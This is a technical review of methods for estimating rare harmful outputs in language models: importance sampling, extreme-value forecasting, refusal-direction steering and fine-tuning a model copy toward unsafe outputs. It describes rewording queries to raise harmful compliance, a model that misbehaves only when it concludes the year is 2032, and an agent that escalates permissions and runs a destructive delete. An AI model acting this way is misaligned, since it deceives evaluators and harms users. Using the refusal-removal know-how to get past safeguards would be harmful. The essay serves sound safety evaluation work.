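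Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers. For each input distribution, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave every method a compute budget of about 65,536 model runs. Using the full budget, plain sampling would find a 10⁻⁵ event about half the time and a 10⁻⁹ event about once in 15,000 attempts. They computed the reference values by plain sampling with about 4.3 billion inputs. A 10⁻⁹ event is expected only about four times in that many samples, so the rarest reference values have relative standard errors near 50%.

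The researchers scored each estimate μ̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. (The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the paper, prints the ratio the other way up. That version would punish overestimates more, and forecasters would no longer get their best average score by reporting the probability they expect.)

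The methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton passed every estimate through a fitted curve, ax^c + b, before scoring it. After this adjustment, both importance samplers beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD, which was barely better than guessing the best constant. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The results also varied considerably between input distributions.

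The fitted curve limits what this ranking can show. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real model would not have. A method whose estimates were all 100 times too low would get a perfect score, because the curve would multiply them by 100. The paper, which also introduces a splitting method in activation space, reexamined the raw estimates. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most severely for those same tokens. Without the curve, the zeros would make the average loss of ITGIS and MHIS infinite, and QLD would rank above them.

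Later work on MHIS suggests it also scales poorly. Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, added a quick gradient test that discards poor replacement tokens before the model evaluates them. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, however, the estimates from both versions were far from the reference values and tended to be too low. Cao and colleagues suspect that the walk rarely reached the event within 65,536 model calls, leaving a tiny effective sample size.

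### Why look for a method that needs no example

Although importance sampling did better in the original comparison, the Alignment Research Center was more interested in extrapolation. An importance sampler has to find at least one input that triggers the event, which is sometimes practically impossible. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. The hash is easy to compute, but no known search would find an input that produces a given code. Treating the code as random still gives a sensible estimate of its probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶ or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

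Hilton described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior, an evaluator would have to forge news articles from 2032 well enough to fool the model. The evaluator could more easily randomize details such as the president's name, but convincing combinations might be far too rare to sample. Suppose inspecting the model reveals three neurons that each check one detail, and the model behaves badly when all three fire. If each fires on one random input in 1,000, independently of the others, the estimated probability of bad behavior is 10⁻⁹, even if no one has seen all three fire together. Developers could then train the model to lower this estimate. Wu and Hilton argue that this generalizes adversarial training, which can only use failures that someone has found.

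Their experiments are best read as a limited negative result for this idea so far, since the extrapolation methods lost to the importance samplers on the chosen measure. QLD did beat plain sampling, and it uses only the activations just before the final layer. The tests also included nothing like a hash function, for which extrapolation should have the advantage. Hilton acknowledged that sampling methods were ahead and said the group had moved on to the theory of simpler networks with random weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as an algorithm that estimates the probability from an explanation of the network's structure, which may be as large as the network itself. Trained models are much harder because they contain far more structure to explain.

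The center also listed the limits of its experiment. Developers could block a dangerous single-token output with a filter, but the behaviors that worry them involve long outputs or many actions. More advanced samplers, such as twisted SMC, might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues studied larger models and more realistic queries. They tried to predict how bad the worst of 100,000 queries would be from measurements on only 100 or 1,000. Their method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types.

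Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the largest scores follow the Gumbel type, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. The scores at the top then rise in a straight line with ln n, which is equivalent to

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

for constants C and k. The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extends it to larger n.

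For example, suppose the top 1% of queries (n = 100) begins at a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% (n = 1,000) at 10⁻⁶. This tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by 0.75, and each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400, for the worst of 100,000.

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each, and the researchers used small subsets to forecast results for much larger ones. Another test used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude for their method and for a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the measurements.

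| Quantity | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make a key word likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one fixed harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than two orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. For 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

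These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line by six, with no way to check that it stays straight. The tests also drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

### What a fixed answer leaves out

For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one exact sentence they had chosen, which contained the dangerous information, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. This takes a single run of the model per query, with no sampling, and gives exact values even when they are extremely small.

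If y₀ is the chosen sentence and the event is any harmful answer, then p(y₀) ≤ μ, because y₀ is only one of the outputs in the event. The stand-in p(y₀) is therefore biased low, often by a large factor. If a model can give the same instructions in a million different wordings, each with probability 10⁻¹², μ is 10⁻⁶ and the stand-in is a million times too small. Jones and colleagues note that swapping the order of two ingredients produces a different output.

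This factor depends on the query, which makes it harder to correct than a constant one. A query that asks for a short factual reply may make the chosen sentence fairly likely. One that asks for a story may produce the same information in dialogue, where the exact sentence almost never appears. The stand-in can then rank the second query far below the first even if the second has the higher μ. Since the forecast uses only the ten highest scores, such errors can change which queries it relies on and the slope of the line. The table's errors for fixed answers measure how well the method predicts the stand-in, and the error in predicting harmful answers could be quite different.

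The key-word measure has a different bias. It is the probability of the most informative word in a chosen sentence, given the query and the part of the sentence before that word. Leaving out the probability of that opening part makes the number larger, so the measure can overstate the risk unless the attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

In a smaller test closer to the real question, Jones and colleagues drew 100 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 when hits were scarce, and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability would pass 0.5. But the probabilities that matter in this test are fairly large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. A query with μ = 10⁻⁴ would produce no hits in 99%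 of samples of 100 outputs, and this test could not distinguish it from one with μ = 10⁻⁹.

Estimating μ to within 10% by plain sampling for 1,000 queries, each with μ near 10⁻⁶, would take about 10¹¹ outputs. Jones and colleagues suggested reducing this number by dropping queries unlikely to be among the riskiest, or by using importance sampling based on knowledge of what harmful outputs look like, but they left both for later work. There was still no way to estimate μ for a single prompt over all the model's possible replies with a practical amount of compute. Angell and colleagues attempted this in 2026 with steered versions of the target model.

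## Activation-steered proposals for harmful outputs, April 2026

Angell and colleagues draw answers from a partly steered copy of the target model, use cross-entropy to decide how much to steer, and reweight the harmful answers to estimate μ for one query at a time. They tested the method on five open-weight chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

### The same question, 10,000 times

They first used plain sampling to see how often these refusals fail. The queries were 313 requests without jailbreak wording from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions. For each query, each model gave one greedy answer, always taking the most probable next token, and then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

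| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from about five queries to about 232. The model gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more when more than 1,000 answers were sampled per query.

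In the last column, a query with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as a query with 5,000, so a single false alarm by the judge is enough to add a query. A query with no harmful answers in 10,000 could still have a μ of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Even these rough estimates took more than 15 million outputs, so repeating them for every new model or rewording of a query would take a lot of compute.

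### Three settings and what they do to the weights

Three numbers define each proposal in the family: a steering strength λ, a mixing share α and a switching point t.

For harmful queries, the steering removes a fraction λ of the part of the activations associated with refusing. Angell and colleagues often used values below 1. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more common but moves the proposal further from the target model. When steering is mild, the logarithm of each token's ratio is roughly proportional to λ, so the variance of the log-weight is roughly proportional to λ². In the earlier example of a 200-token output, halving λ would cut that variance from 10 to 2.5 and raise the effective sample size (ESS) from 0.005% of the draws to about 8%, but fewer of the draws would be harmful.

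Mixing pulls the proposal back toward the target model at every token. The next token comes from

q_mix(token | prefix) = (1 − α) q_steered(token | prefix) + α p(token | prefix).

Suppose steering makes a token 100 times rarer than under the target model. Without mixing, choosing that token multiplies the weight by 100. With α = 0.5, it multiplies the weight by 1/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5), or about 2. Since q_mix is never less than αp, no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α.

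The cap applies to each token separately, so for an output of T tokens it is

w(y) ≤ (1/α)^T = α^(−T).

The method's public code, rangell's *LMTailRisk*, includes an example command that stops answers to harmful queries after 150 tokens. At that length, the cap on an output's weight is about 10⁴⁵ for α = 0.5, and about 7 million even for α = 0.9, when the proposal is mostly the target model. Real weights should stay far below these caps, because a weight gets close to its cap only if the steered model gives almost no probability to each token in the output. But the cap guarantees little, unlike Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which limits the whole weight to 1/α. Angell and colleagues cite Hesterberg's work for their mixture and state that mixing reduces the estimator's variance and keeps the KL divergence from the target model to the proposal finite.

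Switching is more effective against long products. The steered model writes the first t tokens and the target model writes the rest, so every later ratio is exactly 1 and

w(y) = the product of p(token | prefix)/q(token | prefix) over the first t tokens only.

With t = 10 and α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 1,024, however long the answer is. Switching also helps with coverage, because the different harmful endings keep their natural proportions given the opening. Harmful answers often include hedges. In one example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B offers general information about forged documents, warns that making them is illegal, and then starts listing steps. A model steered throughout might leave out the warning, which would give answers like this one large weights. After a switch, the target model writes the warning as often as it normally would.

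The drawback of switching is that the proposal cannot steer anything after token t. If the target model completes a harmful answer only once in 100 tries after a compliant opening, the event rate by that route stays near 1% and the relative variance of a single draw, V, is at least 99. A V of 99 would still be far below the 10,000 for plain sampling at μ = 10⁻⁴. Switching helps much less with answers that begin like a refusal and turn harmful later, because steering makes their openings rarer.

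### One setting for every query

Angell and colleagues choose the three numbers from a grid, using a simplified form of the cross-entropy method:

1. Take 10% of the queries, about 31 of the 313, and draw answers to them, each with a randomly chosen setting.
2. Judge the answers and compute their importance weights.
3. For every setting on the grid, compute the weighted log-probability of the harmful answers, and keep the setting with the highest total.
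4. Use that setting to draw new answers to every query, and estimate μ from those.

Step 3 needs no new samples, because the evaluator only computes each setting's probability of producing the answers already drawn. The search also needs no intermediate thresholds, because some settings produce harmful answers immediately. Fitting three numbers is much less likely to overfit than fitting a separate parameter for every choice. The final estimates stay unbiased because step 4 uses new answers.

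Pooling the queries creates a different problem, because the unknown μ is a constant factor in the objective for a single query but differs between queries. If the evaluator sums the objective over 31 queries without adjustment, a query with μ = 0.1 counts 1,000 times as much as one with μ = 10⁻⁴. The selected setting would then suit the queries for which plain sampling already works, and could be too weak for the rare ones. Dividing each query's total by its estimated μ would fix the imbalance, although the estimates for the rarest queries would be noisy.

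Using one setting for every query avoids a separate search for each, but queries differ in how much steering they need. A query with μ = 0.1 needs hardly any, while one that the target model almost always refuses may need a lot.

### How much sampling the method saves

In the main experiment, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 steered answers per query and compared each estimate with a reference from 10,000 plain samples. Most estimates were close to their references for all five models, and the average log-ratio between estimate and reference shrank faster with steered samples than with plain ones. They report that steering needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 steered samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

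If the second claim is right, and 500 steered answers give as much information as 5,000 to 10,000 plain ones, they are equivalent to a plain sample that contains between half an event and one event on average. The relative standard error would then be between 100% and 140%, so the estimate gives an order of magnitude at best. V would be between 500 and 1,000, whereas a proposal that produced the event half the time in the right proportions would have V = 1. Better steering could therefore, in principle, remove most of the remaining variance.

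The saving is also measured in samples, not computing time. Mixing requires running the steered and unsteered models side by side, and the search for a setting takes extra compute. If a steered answer took twice the compute of a plain one, a tenfold saving in samples would be a fivefold saving in compute.

To test the choice of proposal, they compared the selected setting with a range of steering strengths, using 500 samples per estimate. The selected setting had the lowest mean squared error against the references for every model. From the description, the errors seem to be differences between probabilities. If so, this result supports the search mainly for queries where harm is fairly common, because an estimate that is 10% off at μ = 0.3 adds about nine times as much to the mean squared error as one that is 100 times too high at μ = 10⁻⁴.

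They also estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 harmless but leading queries for each trait. One query asked whether the model agreed that nine-to-five schedules are outdated, and another asked about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", which does not exist. Here the steering added a vector for the trait, and the search also chose the layer. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the event was a score of at least 50 on both. The coherence condition is useful because strong steering can produce gibberish. Steered sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait in these tests.

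### What 10,000 reference samples can confirm

A reference estimate based on 10,000 samples cannot fall between 0 and 10⁻⁴. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ means a single harmful answer, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a more than 200-fold range. At 10⁻³, with ten harmful answers, the interval is 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that this noise affects the comparison for rare events.

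They also left out queries whose reference was zero. Going by the first table, that would leave about 85 of the 313 queries for Phi-4 and 56 for Olmo-3-7B, so the comparison covers the smallest share of queries for the two models that give harmful answers most rarely. The omission can make accurate steered estimates look too low, and it can also hide estimates that are too high. For a query with μ = 10⁻⁵, the reference is zero about nine times in ten, and the query is left out. Otherwise the reference is at least 10⁻⁴, and an accurate steered estimate looks at least ten times too low. If the steered estimate were 0.01 and 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, the estimate would clearly be too high, but the query would not appear in the comparison.

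Estimates below 10⁻⁶ were counted as 10⁻⁶. This floor hides how low the smallest estimates were, and it may also affect the measured advantage over plain sampling, because it determines the error assigned to a plain estimate of zero. When the reference is 10⁻⁴, a zero counts as 100 times too low, but with a floor of 10⁻⁵ it would count as only 10 times too low. With no floor, its log-ratio would be infinite.

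Some published estimates are far too small to check against the study's references. The lowest nonzero estimate is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4 and a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 2 × 10¹¹ answers to produce one harmful answer on average, which would take more than six years at 1,000 answers a second. The estimate is unlikely to be far too high, because an unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed ten times the true probability μ in at most 10% of runs. But it could be far too low if the steered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 itself tends to give. Yang and colleagues note that the smallest nonzero reference in the study is 10⁻⁴, and that precise references for much rarer events would take a prohibitive amount of compute when a language model is the judge.

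### Tests by other groups

Liu and colleagues compared the method with their own on StrongREJECT queries, using Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows averages over five runs with 1,024 samples each.

| Type of query | Reference μ | Event rate under steering | Average estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 44% |
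| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 129% |

Plain sampling with the same number of answers would have standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. The steered model produced harmful answers less often than the target model in the first two rows and only about 1.6 times as often in the third, so steering made the weights uneven and produced few or no extra hits. In the last row, the ESS among the hits was 1.0, so one answer had nearly all the weight. These results reflect this particular setup more than the method's potential, since Angell and colleagues built it for rarer events and reported much better agreement.

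Weak steering is a less likely explanation for the poor result in a second test by Liu and colleagues. They estimated how often a 33-million-parameter story model writes a toxic continuation of one prompt, for which the reference μ was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Steering raised the event rate to 45%, about 36,000 times the natural rate. But the weights of the toxic samples were so uneven that the estimates had a standard deviation of three times μ over 40 runs, each with a total budget of 14,336 samples. Plain sampling with the same budget would have a standard deviation of 2.4 times μ.

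The same group also tested reusing samples after the definition of the event changes. For another story prompt, they set up the proposal for a toxicity score of at least 5, and its estimate was within 3% of the reference. When they reused the samples for a cutoff of 3, which includes milder stories, the estimate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ against a reference of 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, because the proposal rarely produced the stories that the new definition added. An evaluator who replaces the judge or lowers its cutoff should therefore choose a new proposal and draw new samples.

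Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, tried importance sampling from a copy of Qwen 3 4B with the refusal direction fully removed. They did not tune the strength, mix or switch. The task was to distinguish prompts that the original model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it always refused. Importance sampling did worse than their own extrapolation method, and self-normalizing the weights made it worse still. This suggests that a fully steered model is a poor proposal by itself, but the test doesn't cover the tuned method.

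### Rewording the query

Because their estimator needed less compute, Angell and colleagues could study how much μ depends on wording. They asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite each query 25 times, without telling it to make the queries more persuasive. Grok-3 refused four queries related to biological risks, which left 309 queries and 7,725 rewrites. The table shows two of the queries.

| Subject of the query | Model | Original wording | Highest of 25 rewrites |
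| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demeaning someone over their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Taking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of rewording. Suppose rewording made no difference and the estimates scattered around a common value with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The highest of 25 would typically be two standard deviations above that value, so the "worst" rewrite would look about ten times as risky as the original. For noise alone to produce differences of a thousandfold or more, the estimates would have to be much noisier.

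Fresh samples can show whether the high estimates are real. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the queries and drew 100 unsteered answers to each original and to its highest-ranked rewrite. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because these answers were unsteered and played no part in choosing the rewrites, neither selection nor extreme weights can explain the increase. In another check with 200 unsteered answers per rewrite, the harmful shares were consistent with the steered estimates, although this comparison left out estimates of zero.

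The follow-up confirms the high values but does not test the low ones. In the first row of the table, a change of wording appears to raise μ by a factor of 300 million, but some of that increase could come from an original estimate that is much too low. 100 plain answers are too few to distinguish 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻¹². The checks also covered only the worst rewrites, so they do not show the effect of a typical rewording.

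Some rewrites also changed the request. In one original, the user calls a credit card dispute the only way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewrite mentions the dispute and admits fault, but doesn't mention tricking the shop. A model may answer the rewrite more readily because the request is milder. Angell and colleagues judged the rewrites to be generally equivalent in meaning, and most of the examples they print seem to be close paraphrases.

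### Predicting the worst unseen query

Since one wording says little about the next, they used the whole collection to predict how bad the worst of n new queries would be. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose μ is at most τ. If the new queries are independent draws from the same source, the chance that at least one has a μ above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of queries have a μ above 0.1, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F directly from an evaluation set, without assuming any shape for its tail. They randomly assigned 30% of the rewrites to that set and treated the other 70% as deployment queries. The predictions closely matched the results at different values of τ.

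This test was easy because it split rewrites, rather than original queries, between the evaluation and deployment sets. The chance that all 25 versions of a query landed in the deployment set is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every "unseen" query was a paraphrase of one in the evaluation set. Keeping all versions of a query in the same set would have tested prediction for new requests. The deployment risks were also steered estimates, so any bias from the judge or from poor coverage would affect both sets, and the predictions would still match.

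Without a model of the tail, the method also cannot predict anything worse than the worst evaluation query. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation rewrites has a μ above τ, the formula gives zero for any n, even though up to about 0.13% of queries could still exceed τ. At 0.13%, 1,000 new queries would have a 73% chance of including at least one. Jones and colleagues' extrapolation addresses this gap, and Angell and colleagues propose applying it to their estimates of μ instead of the probability of one fixed answer. The methods fit together well because the extrapolation relies on the riskiest queries, for which μ is largest and easiest to check by plain sampling.

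### Where the method applies

Steering activations requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of a commercial model usually don't have. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only the output logits and the ability to write the start of an answer.

The evaluator also needs examples of the behavior to compute the steering direction, and harmful answers to choose the settings. Yang and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because such examples may be impossible to get for events as rare as the ones they studied. Public collections of harmful requests make the requirement easy to meet for ordinary misuse, but it is harder to meet for a failure that nobody has seen.

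Angell and colleagues list the judge as another source of error, and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge fails to notice. They chose small, existing sets of queries partly because harm had to be common enough for plain sampling to provide reference values. They could not validate the method on typical harmless prompts, because these almost never produce sycophantic or hallucinated answers. They think a realistic model of what users send would be an especially valuable next step.

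All the experiments used single questions and models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The formulas extend to reasoning models and conversations, but the experiments did not cover either case. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. For a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights of the model's turns. The user's turns cancel out if the same simulated user writes them under both models. Length is the main difficulty in both cases. Even mild steering throughout 2,000 tokens of reasoning would make the weights far too uneven for any practical sample size, so sampling would have to switch back to the target model early in the reasoning.

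## Training the proposal's weights, and where the cross-entropy method failed, September 2026

If nobody has seen a failure, an evaluator has no harmful answers from which to build a steering direction. Yang and colleagues developed Iterative Unalignment, which needs no examples of the event. It trains a copy of the target model until the event becomes common, then uses the copy as the proposal in ordinary importance sampling. They tested it on events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ and tried the cross-entropy method (CEM) on some of the same events.

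The proposal is the target model with a change δ added to its weights. A single δ alters the next-token probabilities after every prefix, so the evaluator doesn't have to specify the steering prefix by prefix. Yang and colleagues trained δ with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. Training all the weights worked about equally well in early trials but took more compute.

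They believe this kind of proposal is new, although an appendix to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) had already suggested fine-tuning a model toward extreme outputs and sampling from it as future work.

### A search signal separate from the event

The event itself provides almost no training signal at first. Iterative Unalignment draws 38,400 outputs during training, and when μ is 10⁻⁸, there is a 99.96% chance that the target model would produce no hit in that many tries. Classical methods use a graded score both to define the event and to rank the misses. Yang and colleagues keep the event as a yes-or-no property and guide the training with a separate quantity, which they call a surrogate. The surrogate is not used in the final estimate. It has to be differentiable, meaning that the evaluator can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it.

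Most of their events are the appearance of a particular token v anywhere in an output of L tokens. The search signal is then the average log-probability of v along the output,

S(y) = (1/L) Σ ln q(v | prefix),

which has a useful value even for outputs that never contain v. The logarithm is important here. Raising the logit of v raises ln q(v) at a rate of 1 − q(v), which is close to 1 when v is extremely rare. The same change raises q(v) itself at a rate of about q(v), or 10⁻¹⁰ for a token of that probability, which is too little to train on.

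For a more complicated event, the signal will not match exactly, and it can fall short in recall or precision. Recall is the share of the event that lies among the outputs the signal favors, and precision is the share of those favored outputs that belong to the event. Low precision wastes samples, but if one steered output in ten is a hit and the hits keep their natural proportions, the relative variance of a single draw, V, is only 9, and 900 draws give a relative standard error of 10%. Low recall can ruin the estimate. A signal that favored route A but not route B would lead to the proposal in the two-route example, where V is about 810,000 and nearly every run gives an estimate ten times too low.

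Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal for the delete command alone would cover the whole event, because the event cannot happen without the command, but it would also favor many attempts that fail for lack of permission. A signal for only one way of gaining permissions would leave out the others.

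They tested the effect of a mismatch on a small scale with a proposal trained to produce the token "connect". They applied it to wider events, which other tokens could also satisfy, and to narrower ones, which required additional tokens. The error was lowest when the event matched the training signal and grew as the event became wider or narrower. Liu and colleagues prove that even a proposal with zero variance for one event fails on a wider event, because it gives the added outputs zero probability.

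### Restraining the signal

With nothing to restrain it, the training would end in a model that writes v at every position. Yang and colleagues therefore maximize the average of

S(y) − λ R(y),

where R measures how far the proposal has moved from the target model and λ sets how much that counts. R is a KL divergence computed at every step of the output and added up:

R(y) = Σ over steps Σ over tokens u of q(u | prefix) ln [q(u | prefix)/p(u | prefix)].

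The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, so each prefix provides information about all 50,257 possible next tokens in GPT-2, not only the one drawn. The average of R over the proposal's outputs is KL(q ‖ p), the KL divergence between the proposal q and the target model p. This is called the reverse KL because the cross-entropy method minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the target's outputs.

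The result is sensitive to λ. For example, suppose outputs have ten tokens and v has a probability of 10⁻⁹ at every position, whatever the prefix. Then μ is about 10⁻⁸, and nearly every event output contains v exactly once. Training with a fixed λ until the objective stops improving would give the following proposals.

| λ | Probability of v at each position | Event rate | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
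| 10 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 135 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 12% | 8 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 68% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 48% | 99.9% | 77 |
| 0.005 | 88% | practically 100% | 22 million |

In the last row almost every draw is a hit, but a typical draw contains v about nine times, which the target model would never do. An estimate of μ from 1,000 draws would usually be below 10⁻³⁰. Yang and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they kept λ fixed, with severe underestimates under a weak penalty and too few hits under a strong one.

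### Why the penalty is not the variance itself

Using the chi-square divergence as the penalty would target exactly the part of the variance that comes from uneven weights, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the proposal's own draws. The worse the proposal covers a route, the more that route adds to χ² and the less likely it is to appear in the sample. In the two-route example, the true χ² is about 405,000, and practically all of it comes from B, but 1,999 runs out of 2,000 contain no B. Every hit in those runs is an A, which makes up 10% of the event under the target model and nearly 100% under the proposal, so even an evaluator who knew μ would calculate (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

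The reverse KL within the event is the average of ln[q(y | E)/q*(y)] over hits, where q* is the target model conditioned on the event. In the same runs, each A contributes ln(1/0.1) = 2.3, which is also the true reverse KL because B's contribution is negligible. The draws don't reveal the shortage of B, but they do reveal the excess of A, which is what reverse KL measures. In Yang and colleagues' toy simulation, most batches underestimated χ², but the estimates of reverse KL clustered around the true value.

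They penalize the divergence over all outputs, not just hits, because hits can be scarce early in training. This penalty still favors the right proportions. In the two-route example, raising the event rate to 50% gives a divergence of 3.9 if A and B keep their natural proportions, and 5.1 if the increase comes through A alone.

The weakness of reverse KL is that it barely penalizes dropping a minor route. Losing a route that holds 10% of μ adds only −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, which a strong search signal can easily outweigh. However, that loss would also make a typical estimate only 10% too low. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for sampling a model's rare outputs, shows that the logarithm of an estimate can fall below ln μ by at most the reverse KL measured on the same hits. In the two-route example, this bound is 2.3, a factor of ten, which exactly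 matches the error. Across 4,968 samplers in the benchmark, the size of the logarithmic error had a rank correlation of 0.85 with reverse KL. Reverse KL is therefore a reasonable guide to the error of a typical run, while χ² also accounts for rare, enormous overestimates. Neither the penalty nor the bound restores a route that the search signal has missed, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tried several other penalties:

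- A step-by-step version of chi-square. The exact version multiplies each step's divergence by the square of the prefix's importance weight, which makes it very unstable, so they left those factors out. The weights of the hits still spread over many more orders of magnitude than with reverse KL.
- The divergence in the other direction, measured on the target model's own outputs. For an event with a probability near 10⁻⁹, a batch of 128 such outputs would contain a hit about once in seven million batches, so the penalty provided no information about the event and failed to prevent concentration.
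- Reverse KL applied only to hits. The penalty was then zero in the early rounds, when there were none, and nothing held the signal back.
- The divergence in the other direction at each step, but on outputs from the proposal. This did about as well as their choice on one profanity event, with a pooled estimate of 0.94μ against 0.98μ.

The last comparison suggests that drawing the outputs from the proposal and penalizing all of them matters more than the direction of the divergence at each step.

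### The training loop

Each proposal starts as an exact copy of the target model, with λ = 10. The procedure for single-token events is:

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal.
2. Compute the importance weight of each output and check whether it is a hit.
3. Average S − λR over the batch, and change the weights of the model by one small step in the direction that raises it. The drawn outputs stay fixed during this calculation.
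4. Compute the effective sample size (ESS) as a share of the draws. If fewer than 10% of the outputs are hits, use the weights of all 128 outputs and a target share of 0.005. Otherwise use only the hits and a target of 0.1.
5. Multiply λ by exp[0.01 × (target − ESS share)], but never let it fall below 0.1.
6. Repeat for 300 rounds. Then freeze the proposal, draw a fresh sample, and estimate μ by importance sampling.

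Step 5 relaxes the penalty while the weights are even and should tighten it when they become too uneven, but with these settings it mostly relaxes it. The ESS of 128 draws is always at least 1, or 0.0078 of the draws, which is already above the first target of 0.005. λ can therefore only fall until hits become common, by up to 1% a round when the weights are even and hardly at all when one draw dominates. Later it can rise, but by less than 0.1% a round. The starting value of 10 and the number of rounds therefore matter a good deal, and a different kind of event might need different values.

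The ESS also reflects only the routes the draws have reached. Yang and colleagues describe it as coarse feedback, not evidence of coverage.

### Results on single tokens

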